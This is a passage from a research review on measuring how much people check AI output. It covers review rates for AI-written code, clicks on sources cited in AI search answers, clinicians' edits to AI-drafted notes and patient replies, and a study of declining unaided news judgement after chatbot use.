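The data don't show that this happened. The automated reviewers may have caught as many defects as people used to, in which case fewer human checks did little harm. Pull requests that fix bugs grew 2.6-fold per developer, faster than those that add features (2.1-fold), but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old defects or new AI-written ones. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than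 a new feature. That comparison misses fixes by other people and defects that take longer to surface. It also misses code that works but is hard to maintain, which Vella and Blincoe's respondents grew more concerned about over six months.

### Open-source projects

Outsiders can count reviews in open-source projects, where anyone can read the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counted them in AI projects on GitHub, a platform for sharing code. A person other than the author had reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI.

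That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, however many pull requests they submit, so it seems to come mostly from a few prolific people whose work gets little review, rather than from a general tendency to check AI-written code less. For the heaviest users of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. But it was already well under the average in early 2024, at about 50%, before these contributors had agents.

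Snapshots of other projects show how little review AI-written code can get. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by people with AI are closed without an explicit review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that take place. People who take part are often giving the agent instructions rather than evaluating the code independently. A comment such as "use the existing function instead" shows that somebody looked at part of the change, but counting it as a human review will overstate how much of the code that person checked.

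## Clicks on sources in AI search

When people check an AI search answer, the easiest sign to record is a click on a source it cites. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that people rarely click on these sources, but did not show whether they click less often as they get used to AI answers.

A click shows only that someone opened a page. They may have wanted to test a claim, read more about the subject, buy something or download a form. A reader who didn't click may have known the answer was right, decided that it didn't matter, searched again in different words, or felt reassured by the name of a familiar website. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that references significantly increased people's trust in AI search results, so a link may affect readers who never open it.

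On an ordinary results page, people click to get information. When an AI answer is at the top, they already have an answer, so a click is more likely to be a check. A difference in clicks between the two kinds of page therefore mostly shows how often people still need a website. Clicks on the AI answer's sources are a better measure of how often people check it.

### Google searches with and without an AI summary

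The best-known figures come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which used browsing data from 900 US adults on a survey panel. They had installed an app that recorded the address of every page they visited in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches that month. In April, Pew reran each search to see which links Google showed and whether it produced an AI summary, which Google calls an AI Overview. Google produced one for 12,593 searches, or 18%.

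Pew treated the next web address a person visited as their response to the results page. The last row of the table is 100% minus the sum of the other rows.

| What people did next | Page with AI summary | Page without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |
| Searched Google again or went to another page | about 65% | about 69% |

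The 1% leaves out some checking. A person who doubted a summary and searched for the same claim in other words would be in the last row, as would a person who opened the fourth source in a summary, because Pew collected only the first three. "Ended the browsing session" means the person left the browser for at least five seconds, which includes switching to another program to write the answer down. Pew's searches in April may have produced summaries that people hadn't seen in March, or failed to produce ones that they had. Such errors would mix the two groups and probably make the gaps between them look smaller than they were.

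In Pew's data, Google showed AI summaries for 8% of searches with one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more. Someone who types "facebook" wants to reach a website, while someone who types a long question may be satisfied with a sentence. Searches with summaries and searches without them would therefore probably have led to different numbers of clicks even if Google had shown no summaries.

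*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by Pew's researchers, addressed part of this problem by fitting regressions to 91,121 visits by 647 of the panelists. The regressions included a separate baseline for each person and adjusted for the number of words in the search, whether it began with a question word, and whether it contained both a noun and a verb. People were still less likely to click a result, and more likely to end the session, when a summary was present.

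In their model, a summary changes the log-odds of clicking an ordinary result by

$$-0.681 + 0.123\,Q + 0.124\,V + 0.0194\,L,$$

where $Q$ is 1 if the search begins with a question word, $V$ is 1 if it has a noun and a verb, and $L$ is taken here as the plain number of words. For a two-word search with $Q$ and $V$ both zero, the odds of a click fall by nearly half ($e^{-0.64} \approx 0.53$). For a ten-word question with a noun and a verb, they fall by only about a fifth ($e^{-0.24} \approx 0.79$). The second figure is rough, because the estimates for $Q$ and $V$ are imprecise. Still, the summaries seem to have made less difference to the long questions that most often produce them.

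The model doesn't adjust for what people were looking for. "Capital of Peru" and "cheap running shoes" both have three words and no verb, but only the first has an answer that fits in a summary. Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim.

In the same regression, people's baseline log-odds of clicking have a standard deviation of 1.61, so a person one standard deviation above the average has about five times the average person's odds of clicking. A summary changes the odds by a factor of two at most. If different people entered the panel from one year to the next, the change in membership could therefore easily outweigh a real change in habits.

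### Hiding the summaries at random

An experiment can show whether the AI summaries themselves reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 US desktop users in January 2026 and followed them for two weeks with a browser extension. The extension removed every AI summary for 374 randomly chosen people and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in these two groups said they had noticed no change or were unsure.

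When Google produced a summary, people who could see it clicked on outside websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for those for whom the extension hid it. People clicked on no outside websites in 72% of searches with the summary visible and 54% with it hidden. The two groups behaved alike on searches that produced no summary. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction in clicks at 39.8%, slightly more than in their first draft.

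Summaries therefore cause people to visit fewer websites, but most of the lost visits were probably not checks, because people who saw no summary had to open a page to get an answer. Clicks on the summaries' own sources made up about 8% of all clicks. If that refers to pages with a summary, it comes to about three clicks per 100 searches, which is more than Pew found but still few.

The two groups were equally satisfied with Google and rated the quality of its information equally highly. This is weak evidence that the summaries were accurate, since a person who believes a wrong summary will also be satisfied.

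One of Agarwal and Sen's results may bear on familiarity. Before the experiment, they asked participants to rate how comfortable they were with AI tools, but not how long they had used them. When the extension hid the summaries, the more and less comfortable participants clicked almost equally often. When the summaries were visible, the more comfortable participants made about 0.14 fewer clicks per search than the others, so they evidently treated AI answers differently rather than disliking websites. Using AI may have made them comfortable with it, but they may also have been more trusting from the start.

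The extension sent the remaining 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They clicked less than the other two groups, but many dropped out or installed other extensions to get around the redirect. The people who stayed may have been those who least wanted to visit websites.

### Sources in chatbots

Pew's browsing records can't show whether someone hovered over a link to preview it. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, recorded both hovering and clicking. They had 12 undergraduates ask nine chatbots assigned questions, such as why leaves change color in the fall, and judge the accuracy of the answers. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

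The students hovered over source links more often than they clicked them. The preview can help a reader quickly check whether a source is a university or a personal blog, but it doesn't show whether the page supports the claim. Some hovers may also have been accidental.

Students' satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poorer references. Ouyang and Narechania scored the accuracy of Qwen's references at 2.27 out of 4, compared with 3.25 for ChatGPT's. Students who were satisfied with an answer might therefore have changed their minds if they had opened its sources.

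The students were told to judge accuracy, a reason to check that ordinary users may not have. But the questions weren't their own, and nothing depended on the answers. Twelve people are also too few to rank nine systems by how much they encourage checking.

Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, analyzed records of ordinary ChatGPT use, covering 409,133 sessions on US desktop computers from October 2024 to July 2025. Only 5.4% of the sessions led to a visit to an outside website, and 74.4% of the households that used ChatGPT made no such visit during those ten months.

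The 5.4% is hard to interpret as a checking rate. ChatGPT searches the web for only some requests, so many sessions probably had no sources to click. If a third of sessions had sources, and all the visits came from those sessions, the rate among them would be about 16%. But some of the visits weren't checks. Websites that offer online tools received a larger share of visits from ChatGPT than of visits from Google, and people presumably opened many of them to use the tool.

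The rate also depended on what people were doing. It was 12.4% when the household's other browsing around the session was mostly on sites for software developers, and 5.5% when that browsing was mostly on reference sites. Here too, a change in people's tasks could be mistaken for a change in how often they check answers.

### More clicks in a company's search tool

*AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of Pew's pattern. It studied a technology company with more than 300,000 employees that was introducing a new search tool for questions about leave, pay and other personnel matters. The logs cover 1,226 searches in six countries over two weeks in the summer of 2025. The tool displayed an AI answer for 343 of them, and people were more likely to click on something in those searches than in the rest.

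The log counted a click on any result, so the extra clicks weren't necessarily on the answer's sources. The countries also differed in clicks and AI answers.

| Country | Searches | Showed an AI answer | Led to a click |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 678 | 43.7% | 65.9% |
| Saudi Arabia | 231 | 5.2% | 47.6% |
| Egypt | 205 | 6.8% | 49.3% |
| Qatar | 59 | 10.2% | 57.6% |
| Pakistan | 27 | 14.8% | 18.5% |
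| Philippines | 26 | 42.3% | 61.5% |

About 86% of the AI answers appeared in the Netherlands, where people clicked most. Because of this, even if AI answers had no effect on clicking within any country, 64% of searches with an AI answer would have led to a click, compared with 56% of searches without one.

The tool also generated an answer only when it found enough material, so searches with an answer were more likely to turn up a document worth opening. Some of the other searches returned no results, leaving nothing to click. Employees may also need the document itself, such as a form or the full text of a policy, whereas a summary on Google can more often replace the page it draws on.

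How much people check may also depend on the consequences of a mistake. One employee told the researchers, "I will not sell my house because of an AI answer," and described talking to managers, colleagues and family before a big decision. The search log would not include those conversations. Other employees trusted the tool because it belonged to the company. In a small survey, 13 of 25 employees said they never or rarely clicked the sources in its AI answers. So the higher click rate in the logs is poor evidence that AI answers made people check more.

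### The same people, earlier and later

All these results compare different kinds of pages or different systems, rather than the same people's clicks over time. Pew followed its panel for a month, and Agarwal and Sen followed theirs for two weeks, but neither study reports whether individuals clicked less at the end than at the beginning. Google had already introduced AI summaries in 2024, so many of the participants had probably seen many summaries before the studies began.

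Figures by calendar date exist but are easy to misread. According to AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic*, some data suggest that people click more links as they get used to AI search. It cites figures from Semrush, a marketing software company, for search terms that produce AI summaries. The share of these searches that ended without a click fell from more than 45% in January 2025 to 38% in October.

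The share of searches that end without a click could fall without any change in habits if Google began showing summaries for more kinds of search. For example, if 45% of searches for the original terms ended without a click, compared with 25% for newly added terms, perhaps because people are shopping, the overall figure would be 38% once the new terms made up 35% of the total.

The share of ChatGPT sessions that led to an outside visit rose from about 2.6% to a peak near 6.7% during the ten months that Shi and colleagues studied. OpenAI was making web search available to more users during that time, so more answers probably had links. The share of active households that used ChatGPT also rose, from 4.6% to a peak near 7.9%, which brought in beginners. The overall rise in the share of sessions with outside visits could therefore have hidden a decline among people who had used ChatGPT for longer.

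No published study appears to report clicks on sources by how long people have used AI search. Shi and colleagues came closest, by tracking households' ordinary web searches in the weeks after they began using ChatGPT regularly. They compared 1,008 such households with others that started later. Before starting, the households made about 35 searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo. They made about nine more a week than expected in the first four weeks, and about 14 fewer a week than expected by weeks 20 to 30.

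Some of the extra searches at the beginning may have been checks on ChatGPT's answers, which people later stopped making. But Shi and colleagues point out that a new job or project could also have led a household to use both ChatGPT and search more. Nobody was checking ChatGPT's answers before they used it, so a drop in checking can't explain why searches fell below the original 35. ChatGPT had probably replaced some of them.

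The same panel could be used to study source clicks. A researcher could take households with no recorded ChatGPT use for several months and count weeks from their first session. For each later session, the outcome would be whether anyone visited an outside site from ChatGPT. A second outcome could be whether anyone used a search engine in the next ten minutes, since people may check that way instead. The researcher would need to compare this with the household's usual searching, because 79% of ChatGPT sessions have a visit to or from a search engine within half an hour on either side. The researcher would also compare sessions with similar browsing around them, and report early click rates separately for households that kept using ChatGPT and those that stopped.

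Source clicks are harder to analyze than ordinary searches, because households that haven't started using ChatGPT can't click on its sources and so can't serve as a comparison group. A researcher could follow the same households from their first month to their sixth, but ChatGPT would change in the meantime. Comparing first-month and sixth-month households in the same week would hold the product constant, but people who started earlier may be a different sort of person. Statistical adjustment can't fully solve this, because

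$$\text{weeks of use} = \text{calendar week} - \text{starting week}.$$

A steady decline in clicks with experience would look the same as a steady trend over calendar time combined with a steady difference between earlier and later starters. A sudden drop in the first few weeks would be easier to identify, because its date would vary with when each household started.

The small number of clicks is another limit. If 1,008 households averaged one session a week, they would have about 4,000 sessions in four weeks, and about 220 of these would lead to an outside visit. The sampling error on this 5.4% rate would be about 0.7 percentage points either way, and more if a few households made most of the visits. A panel of this size could detect a fall by half, but probably not by a tenth. The panel also identifies people only by their computer, so a family that shares one would count as a single user,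 and it doesn't record phone use.

Other panels might do better. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) linked the same people's chatbot conversations, searches and browsing over two months. Researchers with access to the conversations could leave out sessions in which the chatbot only drafted an email, and check whether a later search concerned a claim in the answer. Two months may be long enough to see habits form, but not to see whether they last. Researchers could also start a longer panel with *GESIS Surf* (2026), an open-source system that records volunteers' browsing through a browser extension. They would need to recruit some people who had not yet used AI search, which is becoming difficult now that Google shows AI answers to people who never asked for them.

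## Clinicians' edits to AI-written notes and messages

Hospitals can compare the text an AI tool wrote with the text a clinician signed. AI search logs can show that someone opened a source, but they lack this record of what the person did with the answer. Clinicians have to approve a note before it becomes part of the patient's record, and the record system can store the draft, the signed version, the author and the time. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study at the University of California, Irvine, used such records to match drafts with final versions for 71,173 note sections by 241 clinicians. Researchers have rarely used these records to follow individual clinicians over time, although few other kinds of AI-assisted writing leave records this complete.

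### Two tools, and several ways to count an edit

The first tool is the AI scribe, also called ambient documentation software. It transcribes the conversation between clinician and patient and drafts a note, which usually covers the patient's history, the examination, the results, and the clinician's assessment and plan. The clinician edits the draft and signs it. The second tool drafts replies to messages that patients send through a hospital's website or app. The clinician sees the draft beside the patient's message and can start from it or from a blank page.

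The scribe's maker often calculates how much a clinician changed. In a pilot at the University of California, Davis, that Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, describe, the vendor's figures amount to

$$\text{share of words changed} = \frac{\text{words added, deleted or substituted}}{\text{words in the final note}}.$$

If a doctor cuts a 400-word draft to 200 words and changes nothing else, this formula gives 100%, although every remaining word came from the AI. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* instead divided the number of changed characters by the length of the longer version, which would give about 50% for the same edit. A hospital's figures could therefore change abruptly if it switched from one measure to the other.

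Neither measure reflects how much an edit matters. For example, a doctor who corrects a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg in a 300-word note changes only 0.3% of the words.

### Nine percent of the words

The Davis pilot ran for two months in the summer of 2024. Thirty-one volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes, but technical problems limited note-by-note edit data to 960 of them. The median share of words changed was 9.0%, and 14.9% of the notes had no edits. Physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%, so if heavy editors stopped using the scribe, the overall editing rate could fall sharply even if the remaining physicians edited as much as before.

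At Irvine, Cho and colleagues grouped 207 clinicians by how much they changed the number of everyday health terms in their drafts. Most made moderate changes, 28 made very large ones, and four left the number unchanged in every section. Those four may have signed every draft without editing it, or made only edits that don't affect the number, such as correcting a dose.

The Davis physicians also rated 356 of their drafts for errors. About a third had at least one, usually an omission, and 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes. Physicians edited 85% of notes, so if the two samples were alike, they edited at least half of all drafts without finding an error in them.

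Ear, nose and throat doctors reported no errors in any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with edit data. Family doctors reported more errors and changed 8.3%. The specialist figures cover few notes and only three doctors, but they are a reason not to treat heavy editing as a sign that someone is catching mistakes.

A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) presents the notes signed without edits as a sign that doctors are tempted to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. But doctors may have left those notes alone because they had read them and found nothing wrong. If serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rest, about eight notes in 1,000 would have contained one and received no edits. Taylor and colleagues do not report how many of the 19 serious errors were in unedited notes. That number would have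 been more informative than either percentage alone.

### Corrections, additions and style

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 notes edited by 73 clinicians at Irvine in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* Eight coders labeled 713 edited passages, allowing several labels per passage. Tests, procedures and other orders came up in 40.0% of the passages, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Swaps between everyday and medical language appeared in only 7.2%, and changes in politeness or empathy in 3.1%.

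An edit to clinical content does not necessarily correct an error, so these figures do not show that clinicians mostly correct facts. For example, changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" counts as an edit to clinical content. The coding scheme also had no label for shortening or rearranging a note, so coders may have labeled those edits by the content they affected. The coders did not have the recordings, so they could not tell which drafts had been wrong.

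Some of the information that clinicians add was never available to the software. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) studied 30,000 visits documented with an AI scribe and estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's inputs did not support. The clinician might have seen a new lab result or spoken to a colleague after the recording ended. Such an edit improves the note, but it is not evidence that the clinician caught an AI mistake.

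The reasons clinicians give for editing are also mixed. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 users of an AI scribe at Irvine for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*.

| Reason for editing | Clinicians who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Professional style and easier reading | 26 |
| Detail that the specialty requires | 25 |
| Billing, legal and evidentiary requirements | 25 |
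| Accuracy of the record | 17 |

Seventeen interviewees described errors, such as a note that wrongly recorded a spouse's organ transplant as the patient's. More interviewees talked about style, although style edits were rare in the coded notes. The two results are compatible because the interview figures are numbers of people rather than edits, and because a change to clinical content can have a non-clinical purpose. For example, a neurosurgeon may add the number of weeks of physical therapy a patient has tried so that the insurer approves the operation.

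Edits to hedging are hard to classify as either factual or stylistic. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians' edits add expressions of uncertainty more often than they remove them. Changing "due to" to "likely due to" can correct a claim that the evidence doesn't support. It can also be a legal precaution. One interviewee gave that reason for writing "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out.

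### Replies to patients

In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) followed 100 physicians at a Dutch academic hospital for 16 weeks in 2024. The physicians sent 919 replies and started from the AI's draft in 58% of them, but they replaced nearly all of the text in more than half of those cases. By the researchers' measure, only 227 replies, about a quarter of the total, shared at least a tenth of their words with the draft.

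The hospital's system also recorded how long physicians looked at a message before starting to reply, and how long they then took to write.

| Median time | Blank reply | Draft with at least 10% kept |
|---|---|---|
| Reading before starting | 34 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Writing | 88 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total | 157 seconds | 153 seconds |

The drafts saved writing time but added about as much reading time. They were typically around 50 words, which takes about 12 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, so the extra 19 seconds of reading time would be enough to read the draft once, but probably not to look up much in the patient's chart. Physicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages they answered with one may also have differed from those they answered without one.

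In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors who edited AI answers to patients' questions put their effort into scanning long drafts for problems. One complained of "a maze of information".

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues expect physicians to become faster with practice, but they report only pooled figures for the 16 weeks. If physicians do speed up, the reason will matter. Someone who learns to edit more efficiently saves time without harming the patient, but someone who stops reading the draft properly saves up to 19 seconds a message and would look just as efficient in the totals.

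*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies and found that clinicians in early American trials used between 12% and 20% of drafts. In one of those trials the rate later rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but the first figure came from 27 physicians, and 17 nurses had joined by the time of the second. The increase may therefore not reflect growing trust. If the physicians' rate stayed the same and the nurses received half of the drafts, the nurses would have had to use 54% of theirs to account for the whole increase. The review doesn't give separate rates, so some of the increase may still come from a change in the physicians. Only 2.6% of drafts in that trial were used with few or no edits.

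### The same clinicians, earlier and later

The closest evidence on change over time comes from Sweden. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, analyzed edits by 1,295 clinicians between April 2024 and October 2025. They compared each clinician's first two months with the scribe to that clinician's later use, so they measured time from when each person started using it rather than by calendar date.

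| | First two months | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Median editing time, edited notes only | 84.0 seconds | 84.5 seconds |
| Median editing time, counting unedited notes as zero | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Notes without recorded edits | 42.4% | 41.2% |

On these measures, clinicians edited about as much after months of use as they did at the start. This is evidence against a large decline in editing, but much weaker evidence about reading. Editing time was measured from a person's first edit to their last, so a doctor who read a note for three minutes and then fixed one word would have an editing time close to zero, as would a doctor who fixed the first mistake they saw and read no further.

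Sanmark and colleagues also could not see what happened to a note after it left the scribe. If a note had no recorded edits, the clinician may have put it in the patient's record unchanged, edited it there, or discarded it and started again. If clinicians gradually shifted their editing between the scribe and the record system, the figures would change even though their checking had not.

The period figures also seem inconsistent with the study's totals. The overall median for edited notes was 93 seconds, longer than in either period, and 37% of all notes had no recorded edits, a smaller share than in either period. If every note fell into one of the two periods and counted equally, both overall figures would lie between the figures for the two periods. The comparison may cover only some of the notes or give each clinician equal weight.

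Editing may have stayed unusually steady in Sweden because clinicians using the scribe must wait through a review period before they can transfer a note, and because managers can monitor how often their staff edit. Some of the study's authors work for Tandem Health, which makes the scribe, but the person who ran the statistics does not.

*The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) covers 26,583 AI notes from 14 emergency departments in one American health system. Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without the AI scribe, median editing time was 19.2 minutes with it and 18.4 without. The typical difference for the same clinician was 10 seconds, which could easily be due to chance.

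This comparison holds the clinician constant, but it is between AI notes and ordinary notes, not between early and late AI notes. It also excludes periods of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity, so it may miss some of the slowest and most careful reading. Kashiouris and colleagues did not assess whether the notes were accurate.

The researchers followed up with the clinicians in February and March 2026, about a year after the main rollout, to see who still used the scribe. Of 414 clinicians, 202 were active users and 20 had dropped out. Of the active users, 77% used it for more than 40% of their notes, whereas the median during the main study had been 16%. The follow-up did not measure editing.

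As doctors use AI for more of their notes, they may miss more AI errors even if they check each note just as carefully. Suppose a doctor writes 100 notes a month and misses a serious error in one of every 100 that AI drafts. If the number of AI-drafted notes rises from 16 a month to 40, the missed errors rise from about two a year to about five. Some of these may replace errors the doctor would have made when writing without AI.

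*Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* (Heilmeyer, Lyssenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 27 junior doctors at a German eye hospital for 12 months. Eleven chose to keep using a tool that suggests the next sentence of a discharge letter. The other 16, who never used it or gave it up after a trial, were the control group. A senior physician reviewed every letter and sent it back if it needed changes.

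The average number of these reviews per letter fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among the AI users and from 1.27 to 1.23 among the others. Every letter needs at least one review, so the average number of times a letter went back fell from 0.36 to 0.26 for the AI users and from 0.27 to 0.23 for the others. The two groups' trends did not differ statistically significantly (p = 0.20). The AI users also had more room to improve because they started higher. All of these doctors were still in training.

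The count measures objections by the senior physicians rather than edits by the doctors who used the AI. It would fall if the letters improved, but also if the senior physicians got used to fluent letters and read them less closely. Nobody independently checked the approved letters, so the study cannot distinguish between these two causes.

No published study appears to have tracked the share of words each clinician changes over many months. Guo and colleagues say they did not measure trends in their analysis of edited notes, and that editing may change as users gain experience. The data for such a study probably exist, since the Irvine records that Cho and colleagues analyzed span 17 months, and the visits that Jeong and colleagues studied took place between 2023 and 2026. Researchers could plot the share of words changed in each clinician's notes over time, starting with the first. Taylor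 and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor both heavily edited and unedited notes to notice early if physicians become less vigilant.

### What a fall in edits would mean

Suppose such a study found that clinicians changed 12% of words in their first month and 6% in their sixth. The software might have improved, leaving less to fix. The clinicians might also have stopped polishing the style while still correcting every wrong dose.

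They may also have learned to speak so that the scribe would record more of what it needed. Many of the clinicians Guo and colleagues interviewed had changed how they speak during visits for this reason. When a patient points at a rash on the right arm, one of them now says the location aloud. Others name each step of an examination or summarize the plan at the end. Doctors who do this no longer have to type in those details afterwards.

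Adapted speech is hard to separate from habituation because both develop with experience. Comparing new and experienced users in the same month would hold the software constant but would not remove the effect of adapted speech.

The last explanation is that clinicians read less. According to Medical Economics, Australia's health safety commission warned in 2025 that users of AI scribes are susceptible to automation bias. A clinician who skims would make fewer edits of every kind and leave more errors in the record.

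An audit could distinguish these explanations. Independent reviewers would take a random sample of visits, listen to the recordings, and count the errors in each visit's draft and signed note. The following figures, invented for illustration, show what they might find in 100 notes.

| | Errors in drafts | Errors corrected | Errors left in signed notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 40 | 30 | 10 |
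| Sixth month, if drafts need less correcting | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Sixth month, if clinicians read less | 40 | 15 | 25 |

Corrections fall by half in both of the later rows, but the catch rate stays at 75% in one and drops to 38% in the other. The signed notes in the row with the 38% catch rate contain five times as many errors as those in the other later row.

If the drafts did need less correcting, the auditors could check whether the software had improved by running the first month's recordings through the sixth month's version. Far fewer errors than the old version made would mean that it had. If the number was about the same, the clinicians had probably changed how they spoke, or the visits had become simpler.

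The audit would have to be fairly large. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, as in the Davis pilot, 500 notes would include about 27 such drafts. If clinicians' true catch rate were 80%, an estimate based on those drafts would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Counting drafts with any error, about a third of the total, would reduce the margin to around six points but would mix dangerous mistakes with trivial ones.

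Recordings also can't show what a doctor saw or felt during an examination, so auditors could judge only statements that someone made aloud. Omissions are hard to find even with a recording because, as the review *For the record* points out, the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Hospitals using the Swedish scribe would have no recordings to audit, since it transcribes speech as it happens and stores no audio.

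Thorough human review can remove most errors. *For the record* cites a result in which review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. An audit of AI scribes would show whether clinicians still achieve anything similar in their sixth month of use. Klang (2026) gives another reason to measure safety after clinicians sign the notes, arguing that later notes and other AI tools reuse the text, so a small error can spread through a patient's record.

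### Medication alerts and the opposite failure

The main worry with drafts is automation bias, but with medication alerts it is alert fatigue. These alerts warn doctors that a drug they are prescribing may interact with another drug or cause an allergic reaction. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts, depending on the study.

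Override rates, like approval rates, are an ambiguous measure of checking. Suppose 10 of 100 alerts warn of a real danger. A doctor who reads them all and dismisses the 90 needless ones has an override rate of 90%. A doctor who dismisses 90 at random has the same rate but will ignore about nine of the 10 real dangers. Singh and colleagues describe a hypothetical clinician who accepts 95% of an AI's recommendations without evaluating them, and another who overrides a sound recommendation because they lack experience with the drug involved.

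A doctor short of time could easily sign an AI-written draft and dismiss a software alert in the same afternoon without reading either. Both let the doctor get on with the work, although signing accepts the AI's output and dismissing rejects the software's warning. A hospital that measured only overrides would mistake this for too little skepticism about the draft and too much about the alert.

Singh and colleagues also cite research that links alert fatigue to workload and repeated exposure. The range of 46% to 96% can't show how much exposure contributes, because it comes from different hospitals and kinds of alert rather than from the same doctors over time. Separating the effect of exposure from that of workload would require a trial that varied them independently.

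## Chatbot users followed for two to four weeks

The edits a clinician makes to an AI-drafted note don't measure how well that clinician can judge without AI. Someone who loses this ability will catch fewer errors, however often they check. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab tested people's unaided judgement over four weeks of occasional chatbot use and found that it got worse, although the study had no comparison group.

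### A month of real and fake headlines

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, recruited 105 adults in the US and UK through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The task was to decide whether a news headline and its picture were real or fake. People did it in three sessions of about 40 minutes, at the start, after two weeks and after four. Each session went as follows:

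1. People judged four items alone, two of them real and two fake.
2. They discussed each item with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, for up to nine rounds, and judged it again. The chatbot used web searches and had instructions to persuade them of the correct answer.
3. They judged four new items alone.

Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21.3 percentage points on average. People changed their answer in 81% of the conversations where they started out wrong and kept it in 99% of those where they started out right. These figures imply that accuracy rose from about 73% to 94%.

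The researchers had tested the chatbot beforehand and removed the six items it got wrong, so following it was nearly always right. The study therefore had no planted errors and can't measure a catch rate.

On their own, people did worse in the last session than in the first.

| Items judged alone | Change from first session to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Start of the session | −6.8 points |
| End of the session, new items | −15.3 points |
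| End of the session, fake items only | about −26 points |
| End of the session, real items only | about −3 points |

The last two rows come from trend lines that the researchers fitted to the three sessions. The changes at the start of the session and on real items could easily be due to chance. The baseline for the 15-point fall is the end of the first session, when people had already talked to the chatbot. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* instead describes the baseline as their performance before the study.

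Accuracy fell almost entirely on fake items, so people may have become more reluctant to call anything fake. They probably also became worse at telling fake items from real ones, at least on that test, because greater reluctance alone should have raised their accuracy on real items, which didn't rise. For example, suppose they flagged 70% of fake items and 20% of real items in the first session. If they then flagged only 44% of fake items, with the same sensitivity ($d'$), their accuracy on real items would have risen from 80% to about 93%.

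### What the missing comparison group means

Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the fall. Rani and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a comparison group doing the same task without AI. People in their third session of the same paid task may have been bored, or tired after as many as 36 rounds of conversation before the final test. The first session had the same rounds, though, so tiredness would explain the fall only if it grew from one session to the next. If a comparison group had fallen by 10 points on the same schedule, the chatbot would account for about five points of the 15-point fall.

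The items may also have been harder in week 4, and the researchers report no check that the sessions were equally difficult. If each person had received a random draw from all 49 items every time, differences in difficulty would mostly have averaged out. But the researchers write that they distributed the 49 items across the sessions, which may mean that each final test used only about four different fakes. If so, replacing a fake that 80% of people spot with one that 20% spot would lower accuracy on fakes by 15 points.

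Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 for failing attention checks. The results cover the same 67 people in all three sessions, so the fall can't be due to a change in who was measured. The people who dropped out might have changed differently, though.

Other research makes a loss of unaided skill more plausible. Rani and colleagues cite an observational study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (Geng, Lallos-Harrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with high school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved their practice work but made them do significantly worse on a later exam without it. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. The trial is better causal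 evidence than the headline study, but the students were still learning the material, so they may have failed to gain a skill rather than lost one.

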